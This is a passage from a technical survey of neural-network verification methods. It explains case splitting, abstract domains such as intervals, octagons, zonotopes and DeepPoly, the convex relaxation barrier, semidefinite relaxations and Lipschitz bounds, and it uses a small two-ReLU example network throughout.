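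They explain this by how region boundaries arise. Along a line through the input space, a new region begins wherever some neuron's input crosses the threshold at which its ReLU turns on. One neuron can create many regions only if its input crosses that threshold many times. This requires steep slopes or very precisely coordinated weights, and neither random initialisation nor ordinary training is likely to produce them.

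The corresponding theorem bounds the average number of regions per unit of volume, taken over random weights, by (T·N)^d / d!. Here N is the number of ReLUs, d is the number of inputs, and T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly their thresholds cluster. If a network has fewer ReLUs than inputs, the bound is 2^N again. The proof does not guarantee that T stays small during training, which is why the experiments matter. They counted regions only along lines and on two-dimensional planes, even for digit images with 784 inputs.

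Hanin and Rolnick's results are therefore most encouraging for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which they did not test, have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs. If these networks followed the rule N^d / d!, each would have about 20 billion regions, a tiny fraction of the conceivable patterns. Solving a linear program for every region would still take far too long, yet three tools in VNN-COMP 2026 solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, according to Ladner and colleagues.

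A verifier cannot easily compute in advance how many regions a network has. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting them is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more layers a good approximation is also hard to compute.

### Stable neurons

For verification, the total number of patterns matters less than the number that occur within the property's input set. Suppose x1 in the example network lies between 0.5 and 1, and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.1, so both ReLUs are stable: they are always on. The network computes y = 2·x1 on the whole set, and the verifier has no cases to split. A network with thousands of ReLUs is similarly easy to verify if nearly all of them are stable. If only 20 are unstable, at most about a million patterns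 remain.

This helps explain why verifiers can handle local robustness for networks far larger than those in ACAS Xu. A small neighbourhood around one image crosses relatively few of the boundaries. Increasing the permitted distance makes more neurons unstable, and each one can double the number of cases.

A verifier recognises a stable neuron by computing bounds on its input. If the lower bound is positive, the neuron is always on. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the verifier may split a neuron that never changes state.

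Some neurons also become stable during the search. If x1 lies between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable. When h1 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 0, so x2 cannot be positive. Then x1 − x2 cannot be negative, so h2 behaves as if it were always on and needs no split. *Learning to Split* notes that finding such neurons speeds up verification significantly. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier built around looking for them throughout the search. Developers can also train networks to have more stable neurons.

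### Reluplex and lazy splitting

Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. The solver first satisfies the linear constraints while letting some ReLUs have the wrong output, then repairs those ReLUs one at a time.

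Suppose Reluplex looks for an input with y = 2.6 in the example network and starts from x1 = x2 = 1, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.6. h1 and h2 add up to 2.6, but h2 should be 0 because its input, x1 − x2, is 0. The solver can repair h2 by lowering x2 to 0.4, which raises that input to 0.6. But now the input to h1 is only 1.4, so h1 = 2 is wrong. If the solver corrects h1 to 1.4, h2 has to rise to 1.2 to keep y at 2.6, and it no longer matches its input of 0.6. After a set number of repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case.

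In many other problems, most ReLUs never need a split because the repairs succeed or the linear constraints alone rule out a counterexample. This allowed Reluplex to verify properties of the ACAS Xu networks that earlier solvers could not. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. Today's best tools solve many of the same problems in a few seconds, mainly because they compute good bounds quickly.

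### Symbolic and concolic testing of networks

In 2018 Divya Gopinath and colleagues applied symbolic execution more directly with DeepCheck, which translates a network into an ordinary program. The program has too many paths to explore them all, so DeepCheck follows the path of one real image. It treats one or two pixels as unknowns and keeps the others fixed. On that path the class scores are affine functions of the unknown pixels, and a solver can look for values that change the predicted class. DeepCheck found handwritten digits that the network misclassified when one or two pixels were changed.

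DeepConcolic, which Youcheng Sun and colleagues published in the same year, adapts concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing. A concolic tool for programs runs a real input, records the path condition, negates one of its conditions and uses a solver to find an input that takes the new path. DeepConcolic does something similar with activation patterns. It picks a neuron that no test has activated, finds the existing test that comes closest to activating it, and solves a linear program for a nearby input that activates it.

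Both tools generate tests. If DeepCheck finds no adversarial value for a pixel, that does not rule out adversarial images with a different activation pattern, so neither tool can prove a network robust.

### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

Modern SMT solvers avoid much repeated work by learning from failed cases. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought this technique to neural networks with a verifier called NeuralSAT. DPLL(T) is the standard architecture of SMT solvers, in which one part searches for true and false values for Boolean variables and another checks whether those values are consistent with the arithmetic. NeuralSAT has one Boolean variable per ReLU, which is true if the ReLU is on. It checks the arithmetic with linear programming and an abstraction of the network.

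To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the example network, such a solver looks for a pattern in which y exceeds 2.5. It might first try h1 off. The upper bound on y is then 2, which contradicts y > 2.5, so the solver learns the clause "h1 is on". It then tries h2 on, gets a bound of 2 again, and learns that h1 and h2 cannot both be on. The two clauses force h2 off. The bound is still 2 and no choices are left, so the proof is complete.

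These are the same three cases as before. Clause learning helps in larger searches, where a contradiction may depend on only a few of the choices made so far. If the solver has fixed 30 ReLUs but only three of them cause the contradiction, a clause excluding that combination eliminates an eighth of all patterns and applies throughout the search tree. Such short clauses are probably rarer in networks than in programs, because a contradiction in a program often involves only a handful of variables, whereas almost every neuron in a fully connected network contributes to the output.

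NeuralSAT came fourth in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, solving 2,637 of 3,373 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues list 94 NeuralSAT results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. The tools differ in many ways, and NeuralSAT runs without tuning for particular benchmarks, so these results don't isolate the value of clause learning. α,β-CROWN also has a technique related to clause learning, which uses the branch-and-bound search to infer additional linear constraints that tighten later bounds.

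### Making a network harder without changing it

If unstable neurons cause the difficulty, adding some to a network should slow verifiers down even if the network still computes the same function. Li and Nguyen tested this in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) with ReluSplitter, a tool that replaces a stable neuron with three new ones.

Take the example network on the smaller input set, where z = x1 + x2 lies between 0.1 and 1.4 and h1 is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number within this range, say 1, and replaces h1 = ReLU(z) with

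a = ReLU(z − 1)
b = ReLU(1 − z)
h1 = ReLU(a − b + 1)

Since a − b always equals z − 1, the new h1 is the same as the old one. But a and b both switch state at z = 1, so the network now has two unstable neurons where it had none. Li and Nguyen's example goes from two unstable neurons to four, which raises the number of possible branches from 2² = 4 to 2⁴ = 16. Because a and b are never both on, and are both off only at z = 1, at most half of the 16 branches can contain more than boundary points, but a verifier still has to establish this.

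Li and Nguyen started with problems that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They made two versions of each network with the same number of extra neurons, one with added instability and a control without it. On a set of digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN took 7% longer on average for the control version. It took 12.6 times as long on average for the destabilised version, although the median increase was 10%. Many of the problems were so easy that start-up took up most of the running time, while a few became extremely slow. On the image benchmarks, 55 destabilised problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only seven of them could be solved with a 20-minute limit.

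The control is good evidence that instability, not network size, causes most of the slowdown. The number of branches may not be the only cause, because each unstable neuron also needs a relaxation, which loosens the bounds. On ACAS Xu, destabilisation had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN. One likely reason is that when a network has only a few inputs, verifiers can divide the input box instead of splitting ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues say that PyRAT, which came third in 2026, chooses between the two strategies in this way.

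The competition has since adopted ReluSplitter. The 2026 benchmark mixed original and destabilised networks. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, and NeuralSAT solved 90% of them. Software obfuscators make programs harder to analyse in much the same way. They insert branches that never affect the result, partly to overwhelm symbolic execution.

### What a branch means

A programmer usually writes a branch because two situations call for different treatment. A hand-written program for avoiding collisions might test whether the other aircraft is above or below, and an engineer could say what should happen in each case. This helps with verification because a proof can use a separate argument for each case, a reviewer can notice a missing case, and an infeasible path often indicates a mistake in the code.

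A ReLU rarely marks a distinction that an engineer could write a requirement for. Training moves its boundary wherever that reduces the error, and ReluSplitter can add more boundaries without changing any output. Crossing one boundary in a large network may change the affine function it computes only slightly, whereas a program branch can lead to different code. A verifier can still split on a ReLU, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the neuron represents.

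The same difference lies behind a dispute about testing. Software testers measure what share of a program's branches their tests have executed, since an untested branch may contain an undiscovered bug. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They argued that it reflects the variety of a test set better than code coverage does, and reported that images from different classes have fewer activated neurons in common than images from the same class.

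Neuron coverage is a much weaker requirement than covering every pattern. In the example network, the single input (0.5, 0) turns on both ReLUs and so achieves full neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. But it exercises only one of the four patterns, and its output of 1 satisfies the property y ≤ 1.5, which other inputs violate.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing methods for generating adversarial inputs so that the inputs would also activate a more diverse set of neurons. They compared the resulting test sets by how many errors the tests exposed, how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the classes. Raising coverage tended to make the tests worse on all three counts. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target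 when generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it as a rough check on an existing test set, where a very low score could still show that the inputs are too much alike.

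## Why do program abstractions lose precision on wide layers?

Branch and bound needs tight bounds, because loose ones force more splits. Since the 1970s, program analysts have developed several ways to compute tighter bounds than they get by tracking a separate range for each variable. Most of these methods work poorly on neural networks, because a layer may contain thousands of neurons that all depend on the same inputs.

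### Four abstract domains

Abstract interpretation uses simple shapes to enclose the sets of values that can occur in a program or network. An abstract domain is a family of these shapes, with a rule for how each operation changes them.

The interval domain stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so n variables take 2n numbers. It gave y ≤ 4 for the small example network, whose true maximum is 2, because it doesn't record that h1 reaches 2 only if x2 is 1, while h2 reaches 2 only if x2 is −1.

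A relational domain can keep such facts, because it records how variables depend on each other as well as their separate ranges. The octagon domain, which Antoine Miné introduced in the early 2000s, stores bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of variables. This is enough to find the true maximum of the example network when it runs as a C program:

1. The first line sets h1 to x1 + x2. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 − x2 is at most 1.
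2. The first if-statement may replace h1 with 0. The inequality still holds, because 0 − x2 is at most 1 too.
3. The next line sets h2 to x1 − x2. Then h1 + h2 equals x1 + (h1 − x2), which is at most 1 + 1 = 2.
4. The second if-statement may replace h2 with 0. The sum is then just h1, which is at most 2.

An octagon over n variables is stored in a 2n × 2n matrix, with a row and a column for each variable and for its negative. The analysis also has to find every constraint that the existing ones imply, which takes a number of steps proportional to n³. For example, a − b ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1 together imply a + c ≤ 2.

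The polyhedron domain allows any linear inequalities between any number of variables. Albarghouthi traces it to a 1978 paper by Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs. It is the most precise of the four domains described here, but there is no limit to how many inequalities a shape may need. Many implementations also store the corners of each shape, and a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them.

A zonotope describes each variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Different variables can share the same noise terms. For the example network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the inputs to the two ReLUs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Both range from −2 to 2. Over that range ReLU(z) always lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, and a new noise term for each ReLU covers the gap between these two lines:

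h1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
h2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The e2 terms cancel, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 from intervals, but the lower bound is looser, because intervals rule out negative values of y. A tool can compute both and keep the better bound on each side.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network with inputs between 0 and 1 and gets an upper bound of 3, which is no better than the interval bound. However, its noise term for the ReLU is twice as large as necessary, and the smaller term would give a bound of 2.5.

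| Domain | What it stores for n variables | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2n numbers | 4 |
| Zonotopes | n numbers for each noise term, plus n constants | 3 |
| Octagons | a matrix with 4n² entries | 2 |
| Polyhedra | any number of inequalities | 2 |

### Why programs can afford relations

Most pairs of variables in a large program are unrelated. A loop counter in one function and a temperature reading in another may never appear in the same expression, so an octagon that relates them wastes memory.

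Astrée, the analyser for aircraft software, therefore stores ranges for all variables but builds octagons only for small groups, called packs. Each pack contains variables that occur together in the assignments and tests of one block of code. If 100,000 variables are in packs of five, the 20,000 packs have 100 matrix entries each and take 16 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Leaving out a relation can cause a false alarm but never an unsound proof, and the user can add a missing pack.

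Polyhedra can be split up in a similar way. In 2017 Gagandeep Singh, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev published a method that divides the variables into blocks so that no inequality links variables in different blocks. It stores a separate polyhedron for each block and updates the division as the analysis proceeds. The method loses no precision, and its complexity is exponential only in the size of the largest block.

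### What a dense layer changes

In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every input, so one layer merges all the blocks into one. Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, are less dense because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. But neighbouring windows overlap, and with each further layer, a neuron depends on a larger part of the image.

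Without packs, octagons take a great deal of memory and time. An octagon over 100,000 neurons has a matrix with 200,000 rows and columns, or 4 × 10¹⁰ entries. At 8 bytes each, the entries take 320 gigabytes, or about half that if the tool uses the matrix's symmetry. Combining the constraints takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is over two hours at a trillion steps per second.

Even a computationally feasible octagon would often be too imprecise, because it relates only two variables at a time. In a layer of 100 neurons where only one can be on at once, with a value of at most 2, the sum of all 100 is at most 2. An octagon bounds the sum of any two neurons at 2, but this allows all 100 to equal 1, so its bound on the full sum is 100. Intervals give a bound of 200. A polyhedron could express the true bound in one inequality, but the analysis would have to find that inequality among a vast number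 of others.

### Limits of interval analysis

Intervals take little enough computation to use on any layer, but their errors accumulate as the layer gets wider. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) build networks from a few basic operations, one of which copies a value. Intervals lose precision after this operation because they don't record that the two copies are equal. If x lies between 0 and 1, the pair (x, x) lies on the diagonal of a square, but the interval domain keeps the whole square. A line of code usually reads only a few variables, whereas a dense layer of 1,000 neurons uses each of its inputs 1,000 times.

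In an extreme case, all 1,000 neurons in a layer output the same value x between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds 500 of them and subtracts the other 500. The result is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range from −500 to 500. The positive and negative weights in trained networks rarely cancel exactly, but they partly offset each other.

Mirman and colleagues prove two theorems about this weakness. One concerns networks with a single input and a single hidden layer of ReLUs that classify the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. For a radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust within distance α of every point once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), even though networks that are robust on these points always exist. For α = 0.1, that is 25 points.

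Interval analysis loses precision when weights of opposite sign cancel, as they do in a network whose output zigzags with slopes of 1 and −1. The first rising stretch needs a ReLU with weight 1. The network then adds a ReLU with weight −2 to turn down, one with weight 2 to turn up again, and so on. On the fifth stretch, the active weights are 1, −2, 2, −2 and 2. They add up to the correct slope of 1, but interval analysis adds their sizes and gets 9, so an input range of width 0.2 produces an output range of width 1.8. The network can reduce this growth by using ReLUs that switch on towards the left, but the proof shows that the error still accumulates at one end of the row of points.

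The other theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and needs only three points on a line. No such network can classify these points so that interval analysis proves every valid robustness property. Proving every property is a strong requirement because it includes ranges that come arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already shown in 2020 that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The two results are compatible because an approximation may be slightly wrong near the boundary.

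Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as explaining why verifiers could prove robustness for far fewer images than the best networks classify correctly. This seems only partly convincing, because in practice people ask for robustness within a fixed distance of each image, which the three-point theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem that does use a fixed distance applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

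### Zonotopes for networks

In 2018 Timon Gehr and colleagues published AI², the first verifier to use zonotopes on neural networks. Zonotopes suit networks because they handle each layer's matrix multiplication exactly, however dense the matrix is, so only the activation functions need an approximation. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), AI² gave general rules for fully connected layers, convolutional layers and max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each window.

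To handle a ReLU, AI² cuts the zonotope where the ReLU's input is zero and encloses the two results in a new zonotope. DeepZ, which Singh and colleagues published later that year, instead bounds the ReLU between the two parallel lines from the example above, which have slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input. A stable neuron needs no approximation and adds no noise term.

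The memory and computation required therefore depend on the number of unstable neurons. A layer of 100,000 neurons with 10,000 noise terms takes a billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes. This is still far less than an octagon needs, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

The parallel lines fit a ReLU poorly. At z = −2, the lower line 0.5z is at −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed the requirement that the lines be parallel. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) treat the two methods as versions of the same linear relaxation and note that both verify better than DeepZ.

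DeepPoly is a restricted form of the polyhedron domain. According to *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), it stores a numeric lower and upper bound for each neuron, plus a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in earlier neurons. With four bounds per neuron, the number of inequalities grows only linearly with the number of neurons. DeepPoly also doesn't need a matrix of relations between neurons in the same layer, because those neurons are related only through the earlier neurons they both depend on, and the network's weights already describe those dependencies.

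This design has become common. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing network verifiers. The user defines the shape for one neuron, and the language applies it to all the others.

To get a numerical bound, DeepPoly and CROWN work backwards from the output, which is known as back-substitution. For the upper bound on y in the example network:

y = h1 + h2
y ≤ (0.5(x1 + x2) + 1) + (0.5(x1 − x2) + 1)
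y ≤ x1 + 2
y ≤ 3

The verifier gets 3 because it applies numerical bounds only after expressing everything in terms of the inputs, where the two x2 terms cancel. If it replaced h1 and h2 with their numerical bounds in the first line, it would get 4 again. In a deep network, it repeats the substitution of expressions through every layer.

A verifier needs the range of each neuron's input before it can draw the lines, so it must run back-substitution for every neuron in every layer, starting with the first. Loose bounds in early layers make the lines in later layers looser. Back-substitution takes much more arithmetic than interval analysis, but the substitutions for a whole layer can run together as a few large matrix products.

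### Choosing the slopes

The upper line for an unstable ReLU joins the two ends of its graph, and no other straight line is better everywhere. The choice of lower line is less obvious because αz is a valid lower bound for every slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

That choice can be wrong for the property at hand. In the example network, y is always at least x1. To prove this, a verifier needs a lower bound of 0 on y − x1. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two ReLUs, back-substitution gives

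y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

If each slope is 0 or 1, the right side can be as low as −1 in all four combinations, and the proof fails. If both slopes are 1/2, the right side is 0 and the proof succeeds. DeepZ would also succeed, because its parallel lines happen to have a slope of 1/2 here. So the more flexible method can do worse than DeepZ if it chooses its slopes badly.

α-CROWN, from 2021, treats the slopes as numbers to optimise. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe its steps. It first computes ranges for the ReLU inputs, then replaces each ReLU with a lower line whose slope is adjustable, and finally propagates the result back to the input. It repeats the propagation with better slopes, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives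 a sound bound, the verifier can stop the optimisation at any time.

α,β-CROWN still computes its bounds in this way. Ladner and colleagues report that it optimises the bounds for the hidden layers and the output together. For smaller networks it also passes these bounds to an exact solver.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot bring the upper bound on y below 3. The ranges from −2 to 2 are already exact, and for a single ReLU the tightest convex shape over that range is the triangle bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.5z + 1. At x1 = 1, the triangles for h1 and h2 allow h1 + h2 to reach 3.

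Salman and colleagues call this general limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each activation function separately in a convex shape, using only the range of that function's own input. They prove that it also applies to methods based on duality, a standard optimisation technique that gives each constraint violation a penalty weight and searches for the weights that produce the best bound. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions. It doesn't apply to methods that split the problem into cases, relax several neurons jointly or relate neurons through quadratic constraints.

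"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measured how much the barrier matters in practice by computing the best bounds that any method of this kind could achieve. This required solving a linear program for each neuron's bounds, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks, trained on adversarial examples to recognise handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each pixel of its input could change by up to 0.1.

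For 71% of the test digits, a fast relaxation could not prove that this network classifies the digit correctly under every permitted change. The best possible relaxation reduced that share to 62%. An exact solver, limited to one hour per digit, showed that the true share of digits that were misclassified, or could be after a permitted change, was between 16% and 34%. So the barrier accounted for at least 27 percentage points of the overestimate, and the fast method's shortcuts for about 10. The gap between the best relaxation and the true share was much smaller for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one of them, the figures were 17.2% and 14.5%.

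The experiments are from 2019 and used small networks, but the barrier is a mathematical limit of the method, so faster hardware doesn't remove it. It is the main reason leading verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets around the barrier, while still treating one neuron at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the resulting inequalities can include the individual inputs. In the example network, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. The inequality for h1 is the same as in the octagon analysis.

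A ReLU with n inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to generate only the useful ones. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports a fast algorithm that does this and outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier. However, the inequalities assume that each input to a layer varies independently within its own range. In deeper layers the inputs are neurons whose values are related, so the verifier loses some of those relations.

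### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can also enclose a group of ReLUs in one shape. For the example network, a joint shape for h1 and h2 can include the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2. In 2019 Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, which applies this method to groups of up to k unstable neurons. The groups resemble Astrée's packs, but a network has no program text to use in choosing them.

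Larger groups give tighter bounds, so one might expect a group containing the whole layer to give exact ones. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this is false. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
output = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The absolute values can be built from a second layer of ReLUs. The pair (u1, u2) can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2), but when both values are positive they add up to at most 1, so (1, 1) is impossible. A convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must contain every point on the line between them, including (1, 1). The output at (1, 1) would be 0, while the true minimum is 1. A verifier that relaxes each layer separately can't exclude this point later, even if it finds the best convex shape for every layer. The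 example network from the earlier sections avoids the problem because it has only one layer of ReLUs.

Mao and colleagues also show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of neighbouring layers together doesn't solve the problem. Splitting the inputs into suitable convex pieces makes exact bounds possible again, and so does adding certain ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged. The added ReLUs would not help a method that relaxes one neuron at a time, because according to earlier work that Mao and colleagues cite, such methods can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

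In practice, the computation that joint relaxations require matters more than their incompleteness. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, relax only two or three neurons together and use single-neuron linear bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons with a scoring rule adapted from branch and bound, assuming that a neuron worth splitting is also worth a tighter relaxation. They use up to 3^d − 2d − 1 sign combinations for d neurons. They stop at three neurons because the limit rises from 4 combinations for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

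They tested the method in Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, on 344 robustness problems for small digit classifiers. With a limit of just under four hours per problem, the three versions performed as follows:

| Relaxation used for the first round of bounds | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly, one neuron at a time | 202 |
| Joint shapes for a few chosen neurons | 301 |
| Joint shapes for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 |

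Using joint shapes almost everywhere was worse than using none, because computing them took most of the time. The exception was a network that multiplies neuron values and uses softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. On that network, the version that required the most computation solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly. The experiment compares versions of one tool, and DeepPoly is an older baseline, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against α,β-CROWN.

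### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU can also be described without cases, since h = ReLU(z) holds if and only if h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which linear programming can't handle. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for the product of each pair of neuron values and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This captures relations between neurons that separate linear bounds on each neuron miss, but like an octagon, it needs an entry for every pair.

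*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version called the doubly non-negative relaxation. It describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, h and h − z. Products of these numbers are also non-negative, so every entry of the matrix must be at least zero. In an illustration with the same two neurons as in the example network, this extra condition visibly shrinks the set of values that the relaxation allows.

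The relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two of the instances tested, but the networks were tiny, with two inputs and random weights. In a separate speed test on networks with k layers of k neurons, the standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11.

To save memory, one method replaces the n × n matrix in the semidefinite relaxation with the product of an n × 2 matrix and its transpose, so the number of unknowns grows only in proportion to n. The smaller problem is no longer convex, and a solver may get stuck at a local optimum. If the solver is minimizing the network's output, the lower bound it reports may then be higher than some outputs the network can produce. The method therefore needs a certificate that the solution is globally optimal. It found the best solution in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of network, and the certificate never approved a wrong one. For now,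 computing the certificate requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the method as a whole does not yet scale. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

Chiu and colleagues take a more practical approach and build some of the strength of semidefinite relaxations into back-substitution. They focus on perturbations of limited Euclidean length, where the squares of all the pixel changes add up to at most a fixed amount, so the permitted inputs form a ball. The smallest box that encloses a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that factor is 28.

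Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, replaces the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons. But a dense weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and enclosing it in another axis-aligned ellipsoid can add a lot of volume. The new method keeps the tilted shape by storing the matrix that produced it. In the example network, this corresponds to storing the possible pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) as a diamond instead of the square around it. The square has twice the area and includes the impossible point (2, 2).

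The gains are large for networks that were not trained to be insensitive to their inputs. For one classifier of small colour photographs, the results were:

| Method | Proved robust and correctly classified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| β-CROWN, with branch and bound | 12.5% | 122 s |
| New method | 39.5% | 25 s |
| New method with branch and bound | 49% | 49 s |

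Attacks showed that no method could get above 63.5%. The new method takes about ten times as long as α-CROWN but much less time than branch and bound with the older linear bounds. It is efficient partly because only inputs that share a window interact in convolutional layers, so most entries of the large matrices are zero. A fully connected layer would not offer this saving. The improvement would probably be smaller if each pixel had its own limit, because boxes do worst on Euclidean perturbations.

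### Comparing two runs of a network

Some properties involve two runs of the same network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs get the same classification, wherever they are in the input space. A verifier that bounds the two runs separately loses the information that the inputs were close. In the example network, y can be anything from 0 to 2 in each run, so the verifier cannot rule out that the two outputs differ by 2.

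Athavale and colleagues avoid this with differential zonotopes. Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks a zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between them. If each input of the example network differs by at most 0.01 between the runs, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each differ by at most 0.02. A ReLU never increases a difference, so h1 and h2 also differ by at most 0.02, and y by at most 0.04. The largest possible difference is 0.02, but the bound is fifty times smaller than the one from separate runs.

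TwoSafe handled networks with up to 561 inputs and either a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier verifiers for this kind of property reached about 15 ReLUs. The team checked the core of their soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. The guarantee covers only the network's high-confidence predictions, and they propose a weaker version in which a disagreement counts as a violation only if both predictions are confident. They argue that this is reasonable if a person reviews the uncertain cases anyway.

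## What does continuity offer a verifier?

As the comparison of two runs showed, changing each input of the example network by at most 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.02. The same factor of 2 applies to any two inputs, however far apart they are. In general, a function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. Given this constant, a verifier can run a network once and draw conclusions about every nearby input. Many programs have no such constant, because their output can jump.

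### From one run to a proof

The constant depends on how distance is measured. The maximum norm measures it by the largest change in any coordinate. The example network is linear in each of its four regions, where its slopes for x1 and x2 are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Within a region, if neither input changes by more than δ, y changes by at most δ times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. This bound is 2δ in three regions and 0 in the fourth, so the constant is exactly 2.

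At the centre of the input square, where x1 = x2 = 0, the output is 0. Every permitted input lies within distance 1 of the centre, so y is at most 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. This is the true maximum, and the proof needs only one run of the network and no case splits.

For larger networks, the simplest bound on the constant is the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. For the maximum norm, a matrix's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is 2 for both layers of the example network, so the product is 4, which proves only that y ≤ 4, the same bound that interval analysis gives. The product is too high because the change that raises h1 fastest, an equal increase in x1 and x2, leaves h2 unchanged.

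For Euclidean distance, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both layers have a constant of √2, and their product, 2, happens to be the network's exact constant. But the corners of the square are √2 away from the centre, so the bound on y is 2√2, or about 2.83. The maximum norm gives a tighter bound here because the permitted inputs form a box.

### Certificates for classifiers

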